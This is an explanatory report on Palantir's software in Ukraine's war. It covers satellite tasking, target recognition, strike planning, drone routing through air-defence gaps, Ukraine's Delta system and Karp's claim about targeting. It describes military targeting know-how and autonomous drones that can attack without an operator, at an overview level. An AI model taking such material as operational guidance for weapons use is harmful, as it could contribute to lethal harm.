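# Palantir's work for Ukraine's military and Alex Karp's claim about targeting

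## How did Palantir come to work for Ukraine's military?

Palantir Technologies is an American software company that has supplied Ukraine's government and armed forces since 2022, the year Russia launched its full-scale invasion. Peter Thiel, Alex Karp and several other Silicon Valley entrepreneurs started it in 2003, in the aftermath of the September 11 attacks, and Karp is its chief executive. Its data-integration software combines information that an organisation keeps in separate places, such as satellite images, informants' reports and lists of equipment, so that officials can search it and act on it. The CIA, the FBI and the NSA were among its first customers, and the CIA also invested through its venture fund, according to *Ukraine's Secret Weapon* (Grylls, 2024) in The Times. In 2016 Palantir sued the US Army over the Army's plan to build an intelligence-analysis platform in-house.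 Palantir won and now supplies part of that platform, according to C4ISRNET, a defence-technology publication. The company has also worked on Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to use AI to interpret aerial surveillance footage.

### Targeting, and where software fits into it

Targeting is the military process of finding, identifying, choosing and striking a target, then checking the result. Soldiers also call this sequence a kill chain. For example, a drone spots a Russian howitzer behind a line of trees, an analyst confirms what it is, an officer decides whether it is worth the shells, a battery fires, and another drone checks the damage. Throughout, international humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians and avoid disproportionate civilian harm.

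Software can speed up nearly all of this without firing anything. A decision-support system gathers and ranks information or suggests options, while a person makes the decision. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. In *How Tech Giants Turned Ukraine Into an AI War Lab*, published in TIME, Bergengruen (2024) describes AI models presenting officers with options for striking enemy positions and the officers choosing among them. By that description, Palantir supplies Ukraine with decision support, though it doesn't show how heavily the officers rely on the software.

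Karp said on 1 February 2023 that Palantir was "responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine". The word "targeting" is broad enough to cover both supplying the map on which an officer finds a howitzer and choosing the howitzer as a target, which are very different responsibilities.

### The visit of June 2022

Early on 1 June 2022, Karp walked across the border from Poland into Ukraine with five colleagues. According to Bergengruen, armed guards drove them past bombed buildings and burned-out trucks to Kyiv, where they arrived before the curfew.

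The next day Karp met President Volodymyr Zelensky in the bunker of the presidential palace, together with Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister of digital transformation, who would handle the relationship for the next four years. Karp offered to open an office in Kyiv and to use Palantir's data and AI software for Ukraine's defence. Bergengruen writes that the Ukrainians were unsure what to make of a man "making grandiose promises". Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's business in the UK and Europe, instead told Grylls that Zelensky, who had invited the company, "made a very compelling pitch" for access to its technology. Karp and Zelensky were probably both trying to persuade each other, though Mosley's version suits Palantir because it presents the company as the one in demand.

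Zelensky's office published its account that afternoon (President of Ukraine, 2022). According to the account, the parties discussed "further cooperation" in defence, security and digitisation, and Karp said Palantir was ready to open an office and prepare joint developments with Ukrainian specialists. Zelensky welcomed Palantir's readiness to invest and to help "on the digital frontline". Fedorov made the strongest claim, saying that the cooperation would help to strengthen the army and defeat the enemy sooner. Palantir said little in public. It tweeted about the honour of taking part and "the pivotal role of software to Western security", and a spokesperson made similar remarks, as C4ISRNET reported that week.

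Nobody mentioned targeting, and the announcement named no product, price, contract or military unit. It also left out the offer of AI software for defence that Bergengruen later described. A reader in 2022 could easily have taken the "digital frontline" to mean protection from hackers, since Fedorov had used part of the meeting to talk about Russian cyber threats. The presidential office described Palantir's main customers as "investment banks, special services and hedge funds". Secrecy is the obvious explanation for the gaps, as neither side had any reason to tell Moscow what software Ukrainian officers were about to use. The public record of the relationship's founding event therefore contains almost nothing about the work that became its core.

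### Was Palantir already helping?

Palantir was very likely already working with Ukraine by the time of the meeting. Grylls wrote that Western allies had brought the two sides together and that Palantir was by then helping Ukraine "to defend itself". Bloomberg had earlier reported, in *Palantir Signs on For Reconstruction Work in War-Torn Ukraine* (2023), that the company set up operations in Ukraine a few weeks after the war began. The official phrase "further cooperation" also fits, though officials use it freely about things that have yet to start.

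Bergengruen, by contrast, dates the start of the company's work with the government to the summer of 2022. The dates are easier to reconcile if they refer to different kinds of help. According to Bloomberg, Ukrainian officials first used the software to help resettle refugees in the UK, Lithuania and Poland, and the military uses came later. If Palantir helped with refugees in the spring and trained officials to read satellite data in the summer, that would fit nearly everything in the three reports. The exception is Grylls's phrase "defend itself", which suggests military help before June. Grylls doesn't describe that help, and the three reports are not independent because they all draw on interviews with Mosley. There is good evidence that Palantir was present before the visit, but not that Ukrainian soldiers were using its software to find targets by then.

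### From refugees to brigade headquarters

The agreements that followed were mostly civilian on paper. On 25 May 2023, Palantir and the Ministry of Digital Transformation announced a memorandum of understanding, mainly about cataloguing damage to buildings and infrastructure and planning their reconstruction. Schools came first, and Fedorov told Bloomberg that officials needed to know how many children had no school to go back to. The memorandum's goals included a vague line about promoting projects with the armed forces' support, and Palantir agreed to exchange data and experience with the military. The announcement also mentioned in passing that Palantir was already providing software to Ukrainian forces. George Dubynskyi, Fedorov's deputy, called the ministry a "successful point of entry" through which Palantir had reached many other government institutions.

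Palantir next worked with Ukraine's Ministry of Economy on mine clearance. They showed a pilot platform at a donor conference in Zagreb in October 2023 and signed a partnership agreement in London on 3 March 2024. Some 156,000 square kilometres of land may be contaminated, far more than the available teams can clear soon, according to the ministry's *Automation of demining processes and the use of AI* (2024). The platform combines information that changes slowly, such as a field's economic value, with regularly updated information, such as survey results and which disposal teams are free. It then recommends how best to clear a given area, for instance with drones or by traditional methods. The economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko, wanted 80% of the contaminated land back in economic use within ten years.

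Prosecutors also use the software. Andriy Kostin, then Ukraine's chief prosecutor, had recorded about 124,000 potential war crimes by March 2024, and told Grylls that no office could work through so many by hand. The software searches photographs, videos and testimony for links between cases. It might link a rape investigation in Bucha, near Kyiv, to an incident across the country near Kharkiv, which would give investigators a lead if the same military unit was in both places.

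Later still, the ministry responsible for regional development signed its own memorandum with Palantir on planning infrastructure and reconstruction, according to dev.ua's *Palantir will help Ukraine develop its regions*.

Meanwhile, the military work grew with fewer public announcements. When Bergengruen visited Kyiv in October 2023, Palantir had fewer than a dozen local employees working directly with Ukrainian officials, some of them in co-working spaces where they booked rooms under false names. By February 2024, the Ministry of Defence was one of more than half a dozen Ukrainian agencies using the company's products. A month later, Grylls reported that there were more than a thousand users in the armed forces, stationed in brigade headquarters across the country. Mosley told Grylls that "the core of it is still the military work."

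Palantir's formal defence partnerships in Ukraine became public in 2026, about three and a half years after its military role there began. That year it partnered with the Ministry of Defence, the Armed Forces and the Defence Intelligence Research Institute, according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government-backed outlet. The Brave1 Dataroom, a secure environment where Ukrainian companies train and test AI models on battlefield data, opened in January.

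### Who pays, and what each side gets

Bloomberg reported that Palantir was not charging Ukraine for its software in May 2023, and Bergengruen found the same in February 2024. However, the company's earnings data indicated that partner countries had contributed tens of millions to offset its costs. Grylls dates the start of these Western subsidies to 2023. Neither reporter names the countries that paid.

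The first benefit to Palantir was experience. "There is no substitute for a real battlefield," Mosley said in an interview summarised in scroll.media's *Ukraine has been the R&D lab for AI in a military context*. He said engineers can build and test a product in a laboratory and still not know whether it works. Palantir told Bergengruen that its models improve with each strike. If that is true, every Ukrainian artillery mission slightly improves the product. Karp said the company could do things on the battlefield "that we could not do in a domestic context".

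Working for Ukraine also helped Palantir's reputation. The company had long faced accusations that its software enables intrusive surveillance and helps governments track migrants, and now it could say it was defending a democracy against invasion. It could also use the work to sell its products. Deborah Fairlamb, an investor in Ukrainian start-ups, said that at one European defence conference nobody would look at a product without "Tested in Ukraine" stamped on it. In January 2024 Israel's Defence Ministry signed a deal with Palantir for "war-related missions", and the company's executives saw the demand as proof of their tools' worth. Outsiders cannot tell how many such contracts Palantir won because of its work in Ukraine. Karp says his motive is ideological, to "defend the West". His conviction may be sincere, and it also matched the company's business interest.

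At first Ukrainian officials were desperate, Fedorov admitted to Bergengruen. Russia was threatening to topple the government, and they accepted whatever anyone offered. Alex Bornyakov, one of his deputies, remembered no process at all, only "chaos". By the summer of 2022 they had a strategy. Ukraine had some 300,000 technology workers, many of whom had worked for American firms, and Israel's start-up industry offered a model. Fedorov and Bornyakov began to market the battlefield to foreign companies as a place to test products, hoping to build an industry that would outlast the war. "The best way to help Ukraine is to invest in Ukraine," Bornyakov said. Palantir was an excellent early partner because it was well connected in Washington and willing to put staff in Kyiv.

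Fedorov told Bloomberg in 2023 that Ukraine had turned down some offers and that certain AI vendors' presentations looked like "R&D projects". As the country's own defence firms multiplied, officials grew more protective of battlefield data and more selective about which foreigners they allowed near the front. After a meeting in Kyiv, a senior Palantir executive described the new attitude to Bergengruen as "you're lucky to be here."

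### Karp's return and the politics of 2026

Karp, who had come in 2022 to offer software to a government in a bunker, returned to Kyiv in May 2026. According to the President of Ukraine's *President Met with CEO of Palantir* (2026), dated 12 May, he and Zelensky discussed technology for combat and civilian needs and agreed that their teams would stay in touch. UNITED24 Media reported that the team of Fedorov, by then minister of defence, showed Karp Ukrainian AI systems already in operational use for tasks including identifying targets and planning missions. Fedorov also published a list of joint projects, which Meduza's *Palantir CEO visits Kyiv* reproduces. The list includes planning deep strikes, which are long-range attacks on targets far behind the front.

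Two months later Zelensky dismissed Fedorov, according to *Palantir-sjefen hjelper Fedorov* (Poensgen, 2026) in the Norwegian daily Klassekampen. *Ukraine's former Defense Minister Fedorov to open defense tech company* (Ivanyshyn, 2026) reports that on 1 September Fedorov announced a new defence-technology company with Karp as its top investor, and that the two had discussed the plan the day before at Palantir's Washington office. Fedorov has publicly vouched for Palantir's usefulness since the first meeting. He did so as a minister, before any reported investment, but he is no longer a disinterested witness.

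Gonzalez (2026), in *Ukrainian ex-defense minister launches Palantir-backed military tech firm*, warned that the venture could also alienate Kyiv's European backers, because Ukrainian expertise would probably go to American firms. European governments were already uneasy about depending on Palantir. In June the French prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, had announced that his government wanted to stop working with the company, according to The Star's *Palantir faces growing continental backlash* (2026).

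In November, Palantir's head for the UK and Europe said that backing Ukraine had become controversial in the United States, while the company's support for Israel drew a backlash in Europe, Mukhina (2026) reported in *$400 billion US tech giant helping Ukraine is now facing backlash*. The political backlash may well be real, but its effect is harder to see in Palantir's finances. The company reported that its US revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was 104% higher than a year earlier. Grylls valued Palantir at about $54 billion in March 2024, and it was worth some $400 billion by the time of the November remarks.

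## How does Palantir's software help find and strike a target?

Palantir's software puts many kinds of intelligence about a target on one map and suggests possible responses to an officer. *How the Algorithm Tipped the Balance in Ukraine*, David Ignatius's December 2022 column in the Washington Post, describes a demonstration in Kyiv where two Ukrainian officers and a technician showed him a map of the front at Bakhmut. One click brought up thermal images of artillery fire, and another brought up a Ukrainian spy's picture of a Russian tank behind a picket fence. In a working command post, the officers could have chosen a missile, gun or armed drone to attack the positions on the screen, and used drones to check the result. Palantir staged the demonstration with Karp's approval, so the column is good evidence of the software's capabilities but weaker evidence of how soldiers used it.

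### How MetaConstellation gets a picture

Suppose an officer suspects that a Russian howitzer is hidden in a wood near Kherson. The officer can request images of the wood through MetaConstellation, Palantir's software for requesting and combining images and data from many satellites to answer a question about a place. Soldiers can send such requests from a handheld tablet and don't need to know whose satellite will take the picture. The software works out which satellites can fulfil the request, resolves conflicts with other requests and helps place the order, according to Palantir's 2022 brochure *Resilient and Effective Space Capabilities*.

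MetaConstellation can draw on optical, radar and thermal images. Ordinary optical cameras cannot see through cloud. Synthetic aperture radar builds a picture from the echoes of radio pulses, so it works through cloud and at night. Thermal sensors detect heat, and Ignatius notes that an American government agency sells thermal images meant for detecting fires that also show artillery explosions. Maxar, Airbus, ICEYE and Capella are among the companies that sell optical or radar images.

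Palantir estimated for Ignatius that roughly 40 commercial satellites would pass over the Kherson area in 24 hours. That averages one every 36 minutes, but the passes are unevenly spaced and some of the satellites will have the wrong sensor. The company normally used fewer than a dozen suppliers. It could expand to 306 commercial satellites that "can focus to 3.3 meters", a figure that Ignatius gives without a source and probably also got from Palantir. If 3.3 metres is the width of ground covered by one pixel, a howitzer would be only a few pixels long. The officer could see that something was in the wood but would need a sharper image, or a drone, to tell what it was.

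After the satellite sends its data to a ground station, software turns the raw signal into an image and matches it to map coordinates. A gun crew can then use the coordinates of anything visible in the image.

Most of the delay comes before that point. Palantir's *Skykit* (2023), a product sheet, gives the example of an artillery unit 50 miles from its target that orders radar and optical images because it expects heavy cloud. The images reach a ground station within 90 minutes of the request, and processing the optical ones takes less than a minute. Headquarters reviews the images, and the unit switches on its Starlink satellite-internet terminal for under two minutes to download five of them. The whole process takes about an hour and a half, plus any time the unit spends waiting for headquarters. Palantir labels all the data on the sheet "notional", so the timings are illustrative, not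 measurements from Ukraine.

A howitzer crew may drive off minutes after firing, so an hour and a half is a long delay. Satellite images are better suited to finding supply depots and dug-in batteries. Croft (2025), in *The Datafication of War*, a briefing for the campaign group Drone Wars UK, quotes Karp as saying that "no more than two or three minutes" pass between the algorithms starting to look for a target and the strike. Both figures could be right, because the shorter one leaves out the wait for the satellite.

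Palantir has tried to shorten the wait by running recognition models on satellites, which then need to send down only what the models find. It put its software on a satellite called NewSat-27 in April 2022, and customers could order images from it by that November, according to *Updates from Palantir Edge AI in Space* (Ur Rehman and Imig, 2023). But a model in orbit might miss the howitzer and discard the only picture of it before an analyst sees it.

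### From a possible match to a strike

Palantir's *Submission to the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee* (2023) describes the next steps in general terms, without tying them to Ukraine. An image-recognition model searches the picture and ranks possible matches, so analysts don't have to examine every wood and field. An analyst then decides whether a flagged object really is a howitzer, rather than a tractor, a wreck or a wooden decoy.

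Recognition models are good at finding what they saw in training but can fail when the scenery changes. Ignatius, in *A “Good” War Gave the Algorithm Its Opening*, reports that the Pentagon's Project Maven deals with this by having companies compete to build the most accurate models, for instance for spotting a tank under snowy firs rather than in a swampy field. The government picks a new set every month. Palantir's technology chief, Sankar (2023), called the effects of such "brittleness" inevitable in *Testimony Before the Senate Armed Services Subcommittee on Cybersecurity* and recommended continuous testing. The version of Palantir's software that Ignatius saw in Kyiv had a limited set of AI tools, partly because of secrecy rules, so Ukrainian officers may not have had Maven's latest models.

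Palantir told the Lords that a large war would probably create an incentive to tune systems towards false positives, because missing a real threat could be so damaging. Analysts would then have more false matches, such as tractors, to reject. Palantir relies on human review to catch these errors, but an analyst who has just approved thirty correct matches may not look very hard at the next one.

Next the software adds other intelligence about the same spot, perhaps an intercepted radio call or an informant's tip. Palantir told the Lords that this takes almost no time, whereas an analyst might need hours. Some of the intelligence comes from civilians. Fedorov told Ignatius that by December 2022 they had sent 453,000 reports through eVorog, a government chat service. *Palantir in Kyiv*, from razomua.media, lists eVorog among the sources that Palantir's software combines.

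Combining sources can make weak evidence look strong. If the tip is from the morning and the satellite image is from the afternoon, the howitzer may have left in between, yet the tip and the image appear on the same map. Two reports that seem to confirm each other may also come from the same witness. Palantir argues that users must be able to "meaningfully interrogate the underlying data", which here would mean opening the tip and checking when it was made.

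The 2026 war in Iran shows how much old data can matter. Palantir's Maven system helped to strike more than 1,000 targets there in 24 hours, and one strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Artificial Bureaucracy's *Kill Chain* argues that the public debate focused on language models, the technology behind chatbots, and so overlooked the older targeting software in which Palantir was central.

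Once the analyst has confirmed the howitzer in the wood near Kherson, the software can suggest a weapon. It compares the target with the guns, missiles and drones available nearby. Palantir says the officer must also see how effective each weapon would be and what else it might damage. For Ukraine, ranking targets may matter even more than choosing a weapon. "The Ukrainians have more targets than they have ammunition," Mosley told Grylls. A bad ranking, or an out-of-date list of which battery still has shells, could waste scarce ammunition even if every target is correctly identified.

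An officer then decides whether to fire. Palantir says the officer judges whether the howitzer is a legitimate target and relevant to current priorities, whether harm to civilians would be out of proportion, and whether anything nearby is on a no-strike list. The company told the Lords that a human makes this decision and should continue to.

How much the officer's judgement adds depends on time and incentives. If detection to strike really takes two or three minutes, the officer has perhaps one minute, which is enough to glance at a picture but hardly enough to question where it came from. One of the officers in the Kyiv demonstration told Ignatius, "Our goal is to maximize target acquisitions." That goal is understandable for a country fighting off an invasion, but it also pressures officers to approve strikes. Sankar told the Senate that military AI needs a reliable audit trail. With one,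 investigators could later see what an officer had on the screen before approving a strike.

Finally, a drone or a newly ordered satellite image shows whether the shells hit. Someone has to interpret the picture, since a burning decoy can look much like a burning howitzer from above. The result goes back into the system, and Ignatius writes that it helps strengthen the predictive models. Recording a decoy as a destroyed howitzer would make both the count of Russian guns and the models' training data less accurate.

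### Gotham, Skykit and the map on the screen

This work involves more than one Palantir program, though reporters sometimes credit it all to one. MetaConstellation gets and analyses satellite data. Gotham, an older and broader platform for armies and intelligence agencies, connects that data with other data. It can draw on radar, bank transactions and social media to find links between people, objects and events, according to The Insider's *General AI* (2026). Palantir advertises Gotham as powering the kill chain, but Croft points out that it doesn't fire weapons.

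Grylls also describes Gaia, which shows the combined intelligence on a live map. Commanders can use it to see where the front needs more shells and to receive alerts when enemy forces move. Another program, Dossier, presents mission results in slides that update automatically. Mosley said commanders used to ask a question during a PowerPoint presentation and then wait days, or even months, for someone to update the slides.

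Skykit is a portable kit for troops with poor communications. It contains a special laptop, batteries, a satellite-internet connection, a small drone and a camera. Palantir says it can run recognition models without any connection. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Armed Force use Skykit Palantir* reports that the Ukrainian military has received Skykits, citing unnamed sources of the French magazine L'Express. In its own sheet, Palantir says only that the first partners used the kit in support of "ongoing events in Europe", which in 2023 almost certainly meant Ukraine. Militarnyi also writes that a soldier can connect to one of 40 commercial satellites. That may be a garbled version of the Kherson estimate, as Palantir advertises access to more than 430 sensors.

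### Gunners, brigades and a command post abroad

In 2022, Ukrainian officers used the limited version of the software that Ignatius saw in Kyiv. Ukraine's NATO partners ran a much larger version from a command post outside the country, where it could process highly classified intelligence. They used it to find Russian positions, which they sent to Ukrainian commanders. Ignatius credits this arrangement with a large part in the recapture of Kherson, and considers it a "near certainty" that Ukrainian strikes on Russian command posts and supply depots relied on locations obtained this way.

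Fedorov told Ignatius that the electronic kill chain had been especially useful in liberating the Kherson, Izium, Kharkiv and Kyiv regions. Russian troops had left the Kyiv region by early April 2022, two months before Karp's visit, so if Fedorov meant Palantir's software, the company was helping with targeting earlier than most accounts suggest. But Ukraine also had its own systems, including the battlefield map Delta, and Fedorov may have meant all of them together.

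By March 2024 the software had spread to brigade headquarters. The Times introduced Grylls's article by saying that front-line gunners "are getting orders from Palantir software". Grylls wrote more cautiously that commanders direct each unit using the software's calculations, and that a team of gunners in Donbas "might be told" how many shells to fire, at which coordinates and when. The Donbas example reads as an illustration, and Grylls's main source was Mosley. The gunners often don't know that AI has informed their orders, so they can't question its role, and any human check on the data has to happen at headquarters.

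In 2023, a Ukrainian commander described to TIME a scenario for that summer's offensive, not a past strike. The account didn't come through Palantir. Ukrainian attacks along the front would force Russia to bring its reserves out of hiding. Ukraine could then track them with satellites, drones and recognition algorithms and strike them quickly.

### Planning strikes inside Russia

CNN published the most detailed look at the software in real operations on 31 May 2026, reporting from a unit of HUR, Ukraine's military intelligence agency, that uses a Palantir platform called PRISMA to send long-range drones into Russia. Khomenko's *Inside Ukraine’s Palantir-Powered AI War Room Guiding Drone Strikes Deep Into Russia* summarises the CNN report. PRISMA collects data from earlier drone flights, such as where the Russians shot drones down, which areas their radars covered and which routes the drones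 took. It looks for gaps in the air defences and calculates new routes, and operators can change flight plans during a mission. PRISMA also uses satellite images and intercepted radio signals, according to dev.ua.

The unit's commander, callsign Vector, told CNN that it sends out hundreds of decoys, some empty and some with a charge just big enough to destroy an air-defence system. The Public's *The Ukrainian Armed Forces are deploying swarms of drones* quotes Vector as saying that the software lets the unit operate thousands of drones. Vector also says the unit's laptops are its greatest advantage, because the operators work from dozens of locations with no central hub for Russia to hit. HUR chose what to show CNN and had good reason to impress Moscow, so the larger numbers may be exaggerated.

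In these accounts, PRISMA helps a drone reach a target. Khomenko calls it a targeting platform, but the functions CNN described concern routes and don't show how HUR chooses which refinery or airfield to strike. The most likely failure also concerns the route. A Russian crew can move a radar overnight, and a route through yesterday's gap in coverage may then lead the next wave of drones straight into it.

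Fedorov's list of joint projects, published on 12 May after Karp's visit, is consistent with CNN's report. As Meduza reproduces it, the list includes a system for analysing air attacks in detail, AI for processing large volumes of intelligence, and the use of Palantir's technology in planning deep strikes. The air-attack system is mainly defensive. According to razomua.media, it examines the paths, timing and weapon types of Russian attacks. Fedorov did not say how many strikes the software had helped to plan.

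### Who controls the data in the Brave1 Dataroom?

Fedorov also said in May that more than 100 companies were training over 80 models in the Brave1 Dataroom, which had opened in January. eWeek's *Ukraine and Palantir Build Secure AI Lab for Air Defense* reports that the Dataroom holds visual and thermal images of aerial threats, such as the Shahed-type drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. Lunden (2026) reported at the launch, in *Palantir and Ukraine’s Brave1 have built a new AI “Dataroom”*, that its first project was autonomous technology for detecting and intercepting enemy drones.

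An interceptor that selected a Shahed and attacked it without further human input would be an autonomous weapon system, unlike anything in the howitzer example. The risk to people is lower because a Shahed has no crew, but a false match could still send the interceptor after a friendly aircraft. A trained model also needs more work before it can be fielded. In June 2025, *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025) described Russia and Ukraine as still racing to develop and deploy drones with such abilities.

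Access is limited to Ukrainian defence companies that pass security and compliance checks, eWeek reports. Fedorov was less specific after meeting Karp in May, saying "partners" could train their models on real data from a modern war. Those partners might one day include foreign firms. Palantir supplies the software and runs the project jointly with its Ukrainian defence partners and Brave1, the country's defence-technology cluster.

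The headline of Gosselin-Malo (2026), *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*, suggests that Palantir's own models learn from the data. But according to the article's summary, Ukrainian companies use the data to train and validate their own algorithms. The Ukrainian armed forces collect the images, and security checks keep outsiders from seeing them. However, a model trained on the images can provide much of their value outside the system, even if no image ever leaves it. Razomua.media asks whether the agreements specify who has rights to those models, and whether Ukraine will still have leverage over them once the fighting ends.

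## Does Palantir do most of Ukraine's targeting?

Palantir probably doesn't do most of Ukraine's targeting, if targeting means finding or choosing what Ukrainian forces hit. Ukraine has its own software for that, and far more people appear to use it than use Palantir's. Palantir may support most of the country's long-range strikes, though. Its share of all targeting was also probably larger when Karp made his claim than it is now.

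### What Karp said in February 2023

Dastin (2023) reported for Reuters that Karp said Palantir was "responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine" at an event the company hosted in Palo Alto, California, on 1 February 2023. A company spokesperson added that the software helps Ukraine target tanks and artillery, for instance. The spokesperson claimed much less than Karp did, because software can help with targeting without being responsible for most of it. Reuters reported no figure from either of them.

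At the same event, Karp answered a question about generative AI by talking about "huge ethical issues on the battlefield". He asked who is responsible if "you use an algorithm to generate a military decision and it goes wrong". He had also used the word "responsible" to take credit for Ukraine's targeting. He probably used it loosely in the claim, to say that the software contributes a lot, and strictly in the question, to mean blame. If the strict meaning applied to the claim, Palantir would also have to answer for most of Ukraine's mistaken strikes, and nothing suggests that Karp was offering to do so.

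Two weeks later, Karp spoke in The Hague at the first international summit on responsible military use of AI. He said Ukraine's use of AI against Russian forces had turned a "highly erudite ethics discussion" into a top concern, Sterling and van den Berg reported for Reuters. If AI helps the military decide to strike soldiers near a school or hospital, for example, he said people should be able to see which data sources went into the decision and analyze it afterwards. He wanted laws, and especially purchasing rules, to require this. Such rules would benefit Palantir, which sells software with these capabilities. If Ukraine keeps the records Karp described, they could also show how many strikes Palantir's software contributed to.

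Agnès Callamard, the head of Amnesty International, objected at the summit that developers were making a technology "that can encode biases" (Capelouto, 2023, *AI and the military*). Her objection matters more if Karp's claim is true, because a flaw in one company's software could then affect most of Ukraine's strikes.

### What "most of the targeting" could mean

Karp might have meant that Palantir's staff choose most of the targets, or that its software finds them. He might have meant that most strikes involve the software at some step, even if an officer only uses it to check a road on a satellite image. Or he might have been thinking of long-range strikes, where the software could be important even if troops at the front rarely use it.

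Palantir's share of the targeting can depend heavily on which strikes are counted. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Ukraine carries out 1,000 strikes, 150 of them long-range, and Palantir's software supports 120 of the long-range strikes and no others. It then supports 80% of long-range strikes but only 12% of all strikes. Karp could truthfully say "most" about the long-range strikes even if a drone pilot at the front had never seen the software.

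If somebody also looked at a satellite image supplied through Palantir in 500 of the 850 shorter-range strikes, the company's share of all strikes would rise to 62%, even though the same people chose the same targets and hit them with the same weapons. Counting strikes also gives a refinery the same weight as a single soldier, so it could understate the role of a company that helps to hit refineries.

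There is very little evidence that Palantir's staff choose the targets. Bergengruen described Ukrainian officers choosing among options, and Palantir's local team had fewer than a dozen people in 2023. A team that small could adapt software and train people, but it could hardly pick most of the targets along such a long front. The other meanings of Karp's claim are harder to rule out.

### What Delta does

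Delta is Ukraine's own battlefield-awareness system, which shows units a shared map of friendly and enemy forces. *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026) gives an eyewitness account of soldiers using it in an underground command post on the eastern front. Drone footage showed a Russian soldier, framed in red, running along a line of trees. A duty officer entered the soldier's coordinates, and a marker appeared on the map of every nearby unit. Three attack drones were in the air within minutes. The first missed, so the officer sent the location and a video of the attack to drone teams from two other units.

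That kill chain runs from detection to a second attempt, and Méheut and Konovalova never mention Palantir in their article. But they don't say who supplies the satellite images that Delta takes in.

According to The Insider, Delta's Vezha component collects drone video and analyses it with AI, Target Hub distributes targets among neighbouring units, and Mission Control tracks drone crews, their routes and their tasks. Delta therefore does much of the work that Palantir advertises, and does it at the front. A battalion chief of staff told Méheut and Konovalova that artillery used to need at least 20 minutes to fire after a unit reported a Russian position, and now needs three to five.

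Delta is also older than Palantir's work in Ukraine. It came from Aerorozvidka, a volunteer group that began experimenting with reconnaissance drones in 2014 to improve artillery targeting. When Russian columns drove towards Kyiv in 2022, the group's co-founder Yaroslav Honchar used Delta inside the city to combine intelligence, including tips from civilians who saw tanks pass their houses. Within days, Ukrainian troops were striking the columns' weak points. So the electronic kill chain that Fedorov credited with helping to liberate the Kyiv region is at least as likely to have been Delta as Palantir's software.

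Rozouvan reports in *Ukraine's Delta system to become 'only source for data transfers' across AFU* that Denys Shmyhal, then defence minister, said in August 2025 that Ukraine uses Delta to destroy more than 2,000 targets a day. He had just signed a decree to introduce Delta at all levels of the armed forces, so he had a reason to choose an impressive number, and a "target" may be just one man. The figure still gives a sense of scale. Neither Palantir nor Ukraine appears to have published a count of the targets Palantir's software found or the strikes it supported.

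If Shmyhal's figure is right, Palantir would have to contribute to more than 1,000 of those targets a day to be involved in most of them. That is possible, because one strike can use both systems. An analyst might find a gun battery through MetaConstellation, and a drone team might then see it on Delta and destroy it. Supporters of each system could count that strike, so the two systems' claimed shares could add up to more than 100%.

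Delta also has far more reported users than Palantir's software. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *From Civilian Science to Operational Impact* (2026) puts Delta's users at more than 200,000, whereas Grylls reported just over a thousand military users of Palantir's software in March 2024. The figures are two years apart, and one analyst at headquarters may handle targets for hundreds of soldiers. But the gap is so wide that it is very unlikely that most Ukrainian troops use Palantir's software to look for targets.

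### Artillery software, drones and allied intelligence

Ukrainian gunners also have Ukrainian software, including Kropyva and GIS Arta. Kropyva, a mapping program, first became popular among artillery units and is one of the three most-used combat systems in the country, according to *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Palantir's spokesperson gave artillery as an example of what the company helps Ukraine hit. Palantir may well help find Russian guns, but the Ukrainian crews firing back often use Ukrainian software.

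Some of the American targeting software in Ukraine comes from companies other than Palantir. The Hornet, an attack drone from a company founded by former Google head Eric Schmidt, helps find its own targets. It compares its camera images with reference images of military equipment and ranks the possible targets, and an operator confirms one. The Insider reports that if the drone loses its connection, it selects a target and attacks without the operator. In that mode, it is an autonomous weapon system.

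Palantir's role in handling allied intelligence is less clear. David Gauthier, who ran commercial operations at the US government's satellite-imagery agency when Russia invaded, described one route for that intelligence in CSIS's *Space and Data Domain Lessons from Russia-Ukraine* (2025). The agency's analysts had expected to study the images themselves and report their findings to Ukraine through NATO. Gauthier instead arranged for private companies to send raw images directly to Ukrainian forces. Radar images soon followed, although the agency at first worried they would be too hard to interpret. Gauthier didn't mention Palantir as part of this arrangement.

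But some allied intelligence work supports Karp's claim, because Ukraine's NATO partners were using Palantir's software at the command post abroad that Ignatius described in December 2022. Karp spoke of targeting "in Ukraine", which could include work that foreigners did for Ukraine. He made the claim less than two months after Ignatius's report, when Delta was still spreading through an army that had long preferred paper maps. His claim is most plausible for that period, particularly for the targeting of command posts and supply depots. Confirming it would still require a count of targets, since soldiers with drones and binoculars were also finding them along the whole front.

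### Headquarters or the front?

Ukrainian officials say that Palantir matters. At a Palantir event in Davos in January 2023, Fedorov said that Ukraine gathered information on Russian movements in a situational-awareness system such as Palantir's, which the military used to decide what to do. In the CSIS discussion, Giorgi Tskhakaia, an adviser to the digital ministry, called the company's technology a "gamechanger". He was on a panel with a Palantir executive, and he also used the word for Starlink, Javelin missiles and HIMARS rocket launchers. His praise is good evidence that Ukraine values the software, but it doesn't show how much of the country's targeting depends on it.

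Fedorov praised Palantir even more strongly in June 2026, when he was defence minister. He called it an "IT weapon" that the Russians lack and said it improves the military's awareness "at various levels", according to dev.ua's *Mikhail Fedorov about Palantir*. In the same interview he said Ukraine's own system, Delta, can compete with foreign ones. Benzinga's *Michael Burry Is Using Ukraine's Own Words Against Palantir* reports that Ukraine's defence minister called Delta "no worse" than Palantir and said it was replacing Palantir in a growing number of uses, though Ukraine still had both. If that is accurate, Palantir's share is falling.

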